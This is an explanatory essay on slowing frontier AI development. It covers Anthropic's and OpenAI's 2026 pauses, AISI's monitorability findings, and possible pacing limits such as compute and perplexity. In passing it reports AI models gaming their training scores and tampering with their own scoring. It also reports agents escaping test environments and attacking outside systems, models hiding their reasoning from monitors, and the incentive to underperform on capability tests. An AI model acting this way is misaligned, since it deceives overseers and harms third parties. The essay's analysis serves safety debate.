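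In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that help from AI explains Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have contributed much. Anthropic's speed-up could come from the same change, made about a year later. If so, it is a one-time gain, whereas recursive self-improvement would keep adding to the speed.

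Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was rated fully autonomous.

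A model may overrate how much AI models contribute. If Anthropic rated February's work in the same way, the increase since then is more reliable than the share itself. A high share also doesn't prove that safety is behind, because Claude can speed up safety research too. The oversight figures Anthropic released at the same time are more informative. In August an automatic system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so most urgent, so other AI systems do nearly all the monitoring.

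Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also warns against reading too much into its numbers, which describe one company at one point in time, while it was racing. The company expects them to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace.

Progress in research ability is also uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes the tests listed above harder to design. But when METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. As long as people have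 to decide which experiments are worth running, they limit how fast AI research can accelerate.

The most direct evidence on the safety side comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. It studies *monitorability*, or how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Developers commonly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. This method depends on the monitored model writing down what it is really doing.

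AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to erode, and then tracked the properties it depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already reported that AI capabilities had outpaced several risk-management practices, with risks now appearing during development, before any release.

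These findings carry more weight than the measures of speed, because AISI studied oversight itself and doesn't sell models. But they don't show that a slowdown would repair the damage. A slower pace would only postpone the loss unless researchers used the time to find a substitute for visible reasoning, or developers agreed to keep the reasoning visible.

### What people would lose by waiting

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Anyone who shares his expectations has to accept that some people will die because of a delay.

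How many patients a slowdown would harm depends on what is holding medicine back. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. Even with that wait, if a slowdown delayed a drug's discovery by a year, patients would get it a year later. But regulators could make up that year without any new model, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests, as Amodei has proposed. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown, so patients would lose only what the next models would have added.

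A slowdown would also have an economic cost. The world's annual economic output is well over 100 trillion dollars. If more capable AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay would leave output about 1 percent lower than otherwise, a loss of more than a trillion dollars every year until growth slows again. Much of that would have gone to people in rich countries, but some would have gone to people elsewhere, and a small gain in income can matter a great deal to a poor family.

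Another argument for speed is that people learn safety by doing. OpenAI has long defended releasing models in stages so that the company and the public can learn from real use. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* repeats a summary of Anthropic's outlook in which quick experiments solve research problems much better than elaborate planning. Experience with AI partly supports this view, since users found faults in chatbots that no laboratory had anticipated. But this is mainly an argument against keeping finished models from the public. Companies that pace development can still release what they have and learn from it before they train the next model. The Hugging Face agents also showed that developers can learn some lessons before release, and that outsiders may be harmed in the process.

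A pause could even make things more dangerous. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they will have a store of unused computing power when the pause ends, often called an *overhang*. They could then catch up all at once, and safety researchers would have to cope with one large advance instead of a series of smaller ones. gw's account of OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which the company stalled for two years and then used its spare computing power in a few quick steps. Anyone who accepts that account as a reason to doubt METR's acceleration should therefore worry more about overhangs.

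The size of the leap after a slowdown depends on its rules. Companies would probably order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and a limit that rose gradually would spread the remaining increase over time. A short, abrupt pause with a known end date would be the worst case, because companies would have a strong reason to stockpile chips for when it ended.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests asking objectors whether they would still object if they believed that uncontrolled AI might kill or disempower everyone. Those who fear an overhang can say yes, because a badly designed pause might raise that risk. But someone who complains that warnings of catastrophe are silly is disputing the danger, and should say so instead of talking about the downsides of delay. Amodei accepts the danger and still rejects a full stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian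 states would build the technology first.

### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, think people misjudge the danger of runaway machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades, because people adopt inventions much more slowly than engineers improve them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, since owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and governments will be at least as slow to hand important decisions to AI, and they will learn about its faults along the way.

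On this view, slowing frontier development addresses the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means strengthening defences where AI could do harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is advertising or part of a fraud, but a mail provider can scan for fraud, and bank staff can learn to recognise it. These defences work no matter who built the model. Restricting development to a few approved companies, by contrast, concentrates power and means that one company's mistake can affect everyone.

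They have been right that progress is uneven. When METR reported that models were weak at designing evaluations, Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. But their argument is weaker for recursive self-improvement, which depends on adoption by AI companies rather than by hospitals or banks. Staff at AI companies are among the most eager users of AI. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also caused harm even though no customer had adopted them.

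Resilience and pacing are also easier to combine than the debate makes it seem. A bank, for example, would have more time to strengthen its defences if attackers' tools improved more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is close. Their objection applies fully to a ban, but hardly at all to putting outside evaluators inside a company.

### Why some people want development to stop

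Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that pacing is much too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. His advice is to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading Amodei's second essay.

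The length of the *waiting period*, a set time when a company may not use a new model to improve later ones, provoked Häggström. Amodei suggested that the law start with 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend this. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try 14 days on its own. Häggström assumed that there might be six more generations of models before people permanently lost control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

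A forecasting model gives figures of the same order. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These are middle values from wide ranges, but they fall far short of the year or two that Amodei said could make such a difference. The agency would therefore have to make the wait much longer or rely on other limits as well.

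Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be too short, because making the risk very small will take many years. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume as slowly as competition permits if the negotiations fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that the right choices can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it.

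In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that more time might not help at all. In their account, engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce that good behaviour. A much more capable system would have options it never had in training, and might then pursue something nobody intended. It would resist any correction that got in the way, and people would lose the resulting conflict. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, which goes further than the American ban that Senator Sanders has proposed.

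Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei partly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligence. If superintelligence differs from the models of 2026 as much as they think, Amodei's remark about bacteria and human psychology applies to those models too. Amodei would have to reply that capability grows in small enough steps for researchers to test each lesson on the next model before they depend on it. That is a reason to keep the steps small, and a slowdown would defeat its purpose if it ended in an overhang that let capability jump.

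Häggström's fog metaphor leaves out the possibility that driving slowly could help someone see the edge. His passengers also lose only a little time by stopping, but a delay in AI development may matter more to people who are ill and hoping for new treatments.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Economists and philosophers have tried to put both losses into one calculation. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, did so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year, and that people can use it for *T* years and then stop for good. Suppose also that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and that a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. People should then choose the *T* that makes this as large as possible:

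e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life is for survivors. The best *T* is 1/0.01 − 6/0.1, or 40 years. Over that time, incomes rise 55-fold and humanity faces a one in three chance of dying out.

That answer depends on how much people care about becoming very rich. Under another common assumption in economics, that extra money adds less and less to wellbeing, they should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up by 57 percent and a 4 percent risk. But Jones found that even these cautious people would accept much greater danger if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would then be risking lives for longer lives as well as more money.

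Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, takes that thought much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let people keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. People who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept any risk of catastrophe below about 97 percent.

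That is an argument for building superintelligence eventually, but not necessarily immediately, because waiting can make it safer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. In a simplified version of his problem, a successful superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths and a failed one would kill everybody. If the risk of failure is 20 percent today, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 19.4 percent, and waiting two years is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 18.8 percent. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a wait of that length would easily be worthwhile.

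People should wait until the risk has fallen to *d*/(*d* + *r*), where *d* is the death rate and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. After that, more people would die during another year of waiting than the wait would save. The table gives the best wait for different starting points, to the nearest year.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk shrinks by 2% a year | Risk shrinks by 10% a year | Risk shrinks by half each year |
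|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 30 | 19 | 6 |

The percentages in the headings are shares of the remaining risk. In the middle row, the wait is longest when safety research achieves a moderate amount, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves very little and a short wait is enough if it achieves a lot. The figure of 30 years is too high because the people alive today would die at a faster rate as they aged.

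Amodei's slowdown of a year or two makes most sense if safety research works quickly. Lifland's slowdown of many years fits a high risk that shrinks slowly. The table doesn't cover the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think failure is close to certain. When the chance of failure is above 97 percent, people would live longer on average if nobody ever built superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept neither the 1,400-year figure nor the catastrophe scenario.

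Bostrom concludes that people should often move quickly towards the capability and then, when they have the real system to study, pause briefly before using it in full. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion is close to Amodei's view that the time gained by slowing down is worth more now than in 2023, though the companies would have to recognise the right moment to pause and be able to stop there.

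The table probably exaggerates the harm of waiting, since it assumes that AI would save everyone who dies in the meantime. It also counts only people who are alive today, and how long a delay is justified depends on who is counted, even if the assumptions about AI stay the same. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

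Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Suppose that the risk today is equally likely to be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that it shrinks by a tenth each year. If developers go ahead immediately, 72.5 percent of the people now alive can expect to benefit, on average. If they choose the best single wait in advance, which is 13 years, the figure is 84 percent. But if they could spend one year finding out which risk they faced, then go ahead if it was the lower one and wait another 18 years if it was the higher one, the figure would be 88 percent. The gain from 84 to 88 percent comes entirely from learning the answer, so it depends on having tests that can distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 50 percent one.

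## What a company can do alone

A company can stop and examine what it has built without a rival's consent or a new law. AI companies have promised since 2018 to hold back under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their work.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its 2018 charter. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

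The clause covers one danger, a close finish in which both competitors neglect safety. OpenAI did not promise to stop work that was dangerous in itself, and its help would speed up the leader's work.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out which safeguards had to be in place at each level of capability. If its models' capabilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood this to mean that the company would stop building tools it could no longer control. Apart from an exception for extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

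Later promises depended on what other developers did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition limits how far standards can fall, because two companies cannot each be stricter than the other.

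Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026. Covering the change for Futurism, Frank Landymore summarized the reasoning as a question of why the company should slow down for safety while competitors are "blazing ahead." Anthropic's duty to "delay AI development and deployment" now depends on its position in the race. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic cannot make its next model safe and has a two-month lead, so it must delay. If it were level with its rivals, it could apparently continue.

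In the game between two companies, the 2023 promise amounted to holding back regardless of what the rival did, which leaves a company worse off if the rival races. The revised promises are easier to keep, so a company is more likely to keep them. But they offer the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### What stopped in 2026

The companies' halts in 2026 were short, and each covered only part of the work.

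| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
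| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. An *environment* is a set of such tasks and the program that scores them. *Pretraining* is the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

**OpenAI's first pause** followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, also attributes the pause to early evidence suggesting that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework.

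OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own research systems to find weaknesses, and to extend monitoring. When OpenAI announced these measures, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much other work were still on hold.

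By then, OpenAI had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It had also begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Sam Altman wrote that the whole field needed to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Four days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a public split that might put the two companies on different release schedules.

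On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company too had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. Most of the work had resumed by then, with a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The two rivals had therefore probably been holding back at the same time in August, but the public knew about only one of them. If a company reveals its restraint only afterwards, it cannot reassure a competitor that is deciding whether to hold back now.

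**OpenAI's second pause** became public on Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) connected the two announcements. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again in future.

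A fuller explanation came on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had stopped training because an internal research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The halt had therefore begun on 20 September, five days before the public heard of it and more than a month before they learned why.

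OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training and has begun looking for weaknesses in its research systems. It decided for itself that these safeguards were enough to restart. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI also held back a finished model during the second pause. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) named no rival that had also stopped training. President Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

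### What the companies gained and lost

Anthropic's spring freeze is the best evidence that a company can use a slowdown well. By early 2026 it was producing new training environments faster than its staff could vet them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In February it had to discard three days of training because a model had begun to game the scoring. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

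To test what such faults can do, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations of the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. Anthropic concluded that its spring work was a major reason its models seldom do such things, though it admits that some faulty environments still got through. The company was evaluating its own work, which is a reason for caution, but it did compare the same model with and without the faulty training.

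This work was also good business, since customers don't want a model that fakes its results. Restraint is easiest to sustain when making a model safer also makes it better. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that sells well and works as intended, but that might help create dangers later.

How much a company loses to competitors is much less clear. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for lost customers or revenue. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If those models used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 5 percent of the total. The real share is unknown because OpenAI has not said how much of its computing it now monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on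 its new AI safety monitoring* points out.

Customers do not seem to have left OpenAI because of its summer pause. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra, the model whose abilities had worried the company in August, was on the market. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It had more customers than its limited computing power could serve. The two-week pause may also have been too short for a rival to profit from it.

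The pauses may even have helped the companies commercially. Both were preparing to go public and had embarrassing incidents to explain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing shared by all frontier companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

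### Anthropic's steps in November

Dario Amodei announced two steps on 30 November that, unlike the summer pauses, were not responses to accidents. He presented them as first moves towards rules he wants for everyone.

The first is the 14-day waiting period, in which Anthropic will keep any model that advances the frontier out of capability research.

Second, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its alignment work and the security of its model *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers can still use the current models.

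Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He did not say how outsiders could tell whether Anthropic should be satisfied.

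Häggström, who thought the wait far too short, also objects that Anthropic will not adopt a longer one until its competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

The wait is also a weaker restraint than its length suggests, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capability. It is hard to decide which research counts, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful as a researcher.

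The pretraining delay probably sets Anthropic back more, especially with so many staff moved to other work. But only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready to start in November. Meanwhile, it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step. The trial could be useful even if it delays very little, because Anthropic will have to work out how to keep thousands of automated agents from using a new model for forbidden research. A legislator who wants a wait of 60 or 90 days could learn from the result, but only if the company publishes what went wrong as well as what worked.

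Anthropic's shares, which had been listed eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's rise can have many causes, so it is poor evidence that the market rewards restraint, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors will always punish a public company for announcing a delay.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread to others. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the race to the top, and contrasts it with rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

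The mechanism is plausible, because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. It should also work best for practices where a company gains more from the recruits it attracts than it gives up. Publishing a risk report takes little effort, but a rival might accept losing a few candidates to avoid giving up months of progress.

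Bad practices can spread in the same way, because if a company known for caution skips a test, its competitors have an excuse to skip it too. In September, Anthropic reportedly did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had excluded the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson who noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

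A more basic objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence. Each better model raises the standard Anthropic's rivals must beat, which gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

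Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has improved its rivals' habits or how much it has sped up their work, so his judgement is hard to test. But he also writes that the race to the top still partly works for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could lose some ground without losing all its influence, which weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what.

### Who would be in front?

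Anthropic made its main argument against pausing alone in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a coordinated group. A lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that they consider missing. A day earlier, OpenAI had said it wanted "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

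A simple calculation supports Favaro and Clark up to a point. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next and stops for a year. If the second company keeps its speed, it reaches the next level of capability three months later than the leader would have, so the world gains three months and the leader finishes the year nine months behind. If the second company stops instead, the leader reaches that level on its original schedule and the world gains no time. A company acting alone can therefore delay the next level by at most the length of its lead, unless its example changes what the others do.

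Anthropic's revised policy follows the same logic, since a company with a lead can delay for as long as the lead lasts without falling behind. A company with a three-month lead that delayed for six weeks would still be about six weeks ahead. But it is hard to know how long a lead is when rivals keep their best models secret, and a company that does not want to wait can convince itself that it has no lead.

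The arithmetic applies only to pauses meant to buy time for everyone. A company can also pause to prevent accidents with its own models. That benefit does not depend on its rivals, so Favaro and Clark's argument is a poor reason to neglect such pauses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have prevented the attack by securing its systems first. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, where safety takes priority over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires coordination.

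It also matters how bad it would be for another company to take the lead. A commenter in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that Anthropic has no special reason to stay in front. If a sufficiently clever AI can solve alignment, any leader will use one to do so, because nobody wants to lose control of their own system. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve, it makes no difference which company causes the disaster.

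The dilemma leaves out the cases in between, where a careful company would succeed and a hasty one would fail. Anthropic's strategy depends on those cases being common, and on Anthropic being the careful one. Every frontier company can believe the same about itself. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote of the two leading companies that "neither company is acting responsibly," in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A general slowdown would also suit a company that is already ahead, which makes the June statement awkward in another way. Scientific American noted that Anthropic was a front-runner in the race when it called for the slowdown.

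Some people want Anthropic to stop alone for a different reason, which is to change what others believe. Häggström supports this idea, known as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes how it could work. The company would first try every fix it could find and have its researchers verify that the safeguards had failed. It would then work hard to tell the world that neither it nor anyone else, including OpenAI, could build the next model safely. People might believe this because the company would be giving up a fortune to say it, whereas writing an essay costs very little.

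In the two-company game, such an alarm could persuade a rival that the expected harm is larger than it thought, or that the first company really will hold back. Either belief can lead the rival to hold back instead of racing if its own losses from a disaster are large enough. The alarm fails if the rival thinks the first company is merely incompetent, or sees a chance to take its customers.

OpenAI's summer pause is only a weak test, because it was brief and followed an accident that everyone already knew about. It did not lead to a general halt. According to Siddiqui, Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with his staff by September, though researchers had issued warnings and several people had resigned since the summer pause.

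A company can also make its restraint conditional on that of others. In the June statement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too in a way everyone could verify. A company risks less this way than by stopping first, and it gives rivals more reason to cooperate than if it promised to loosen its safeguards whenever they loosened theirs. But Anthropic stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and nobody can invoke the offer until the companies agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

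## What an agreement would limit

The leaders of several rival companies have endorsed a slower pace, but they have not settled what they would slow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless someone works this out soon.

In most proposals, companies promise to stay within a numerical limit. To be useful, the quantity being limited has to track danger, so that a company within the limit is safer than one beyond it. Companies also have to measure it the same way, or they will dispute each other's results. And it has to be hard to game, so that no company can comply on paper while building the model it would have built anyway.

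Using a measurement as a limit makes gaming worse. AI companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible. A limit on capability gives them a reason to make a model look less capable than it is, and few of the usual tests can detect this.

| What to limit | Tracks danger? | Same measure everywhere? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes | Fairly |
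| Perplexity | Partly, but it misses later training | Only with a shared text and unit | No |
| Scores on dangerous-capability tests | Yes, for dangers people already know | Only with shared tests | No |
| AI's share of research work | Yes, for recursive self-improvement | Not yet | No |
| Time between model generations | Indirectly | Yes, once everyone agrees when the clock starts | Only if someone watches how companies use their models |

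### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pretraining, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 45 trillion trillion operations.

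Lawmakers already use such figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion. Companies may exceed these thresholds, but doing so triggers duties such as reporting. An agreement to slow down could make such a threshold the maximum allowed.

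Compute does well on two of the three tests. A computing operation is much the same in every data centre, and a company cannot easily hide the chips and electricity that a huge training run needs. A company also knows roughly how much compute a run will use before starting it, so it is unlikely to exceed a ceiling by accident.

But compute becomes a worse measure of danger every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, then after three years a fixed ceiling will allow a model that would once have needed eight times as much. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. An agreement could lower the ceiling each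 year to compensate, but someone would have to estimate the gains, which is hard because companies keep many of their methods secret.

The companies would also have to decide which operations count toward the ceiling. Besides pretraining, they use compute for reinforcement learning and for generating a new model's training data with older models. If the ceiling covers only pretraining, a company can move its work to those other stages.

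### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures what a model has learned, regardless of how much compute its training used. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next.

Suppose a test text has only two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 80 percent and the second 20 percent. Their product is 0.16, and its square root is 0.4, so the model's average probability per token is 40 percent. This is a geometric mean, which a confident mistake lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

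Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, so a perplexity of 2.5 is a loss of 0.92. A lower loss also means better compression, because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if it predicts that token well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better compressors, and that developers' other methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces.

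GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's current models are below 0.8. Its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the right token an average probability of 40 percent, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50 percent. With base-2 logarithms, the probabilities would be 53 and 62 percent. Natural logarithms are usual in machine learning, and an older figure also supports reading them that way. In 2023 OpenAI put GPT-4's error on the company's own code at just over one bit per word. A loss of 0.91 equals 1.3 bits if the logarithm is natural, but is less than one bit if it is base 2. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have used different code and counted words differently.

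A difference of ten percentage points compounds over a long text. For a 100-token passage, the model at 0.69 would give the whole correct text a probability about 3.6 billion times as high as GPT-4 did. Much of a computer program is easy to predict, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from places where predicting the next token requires working out what the program does.

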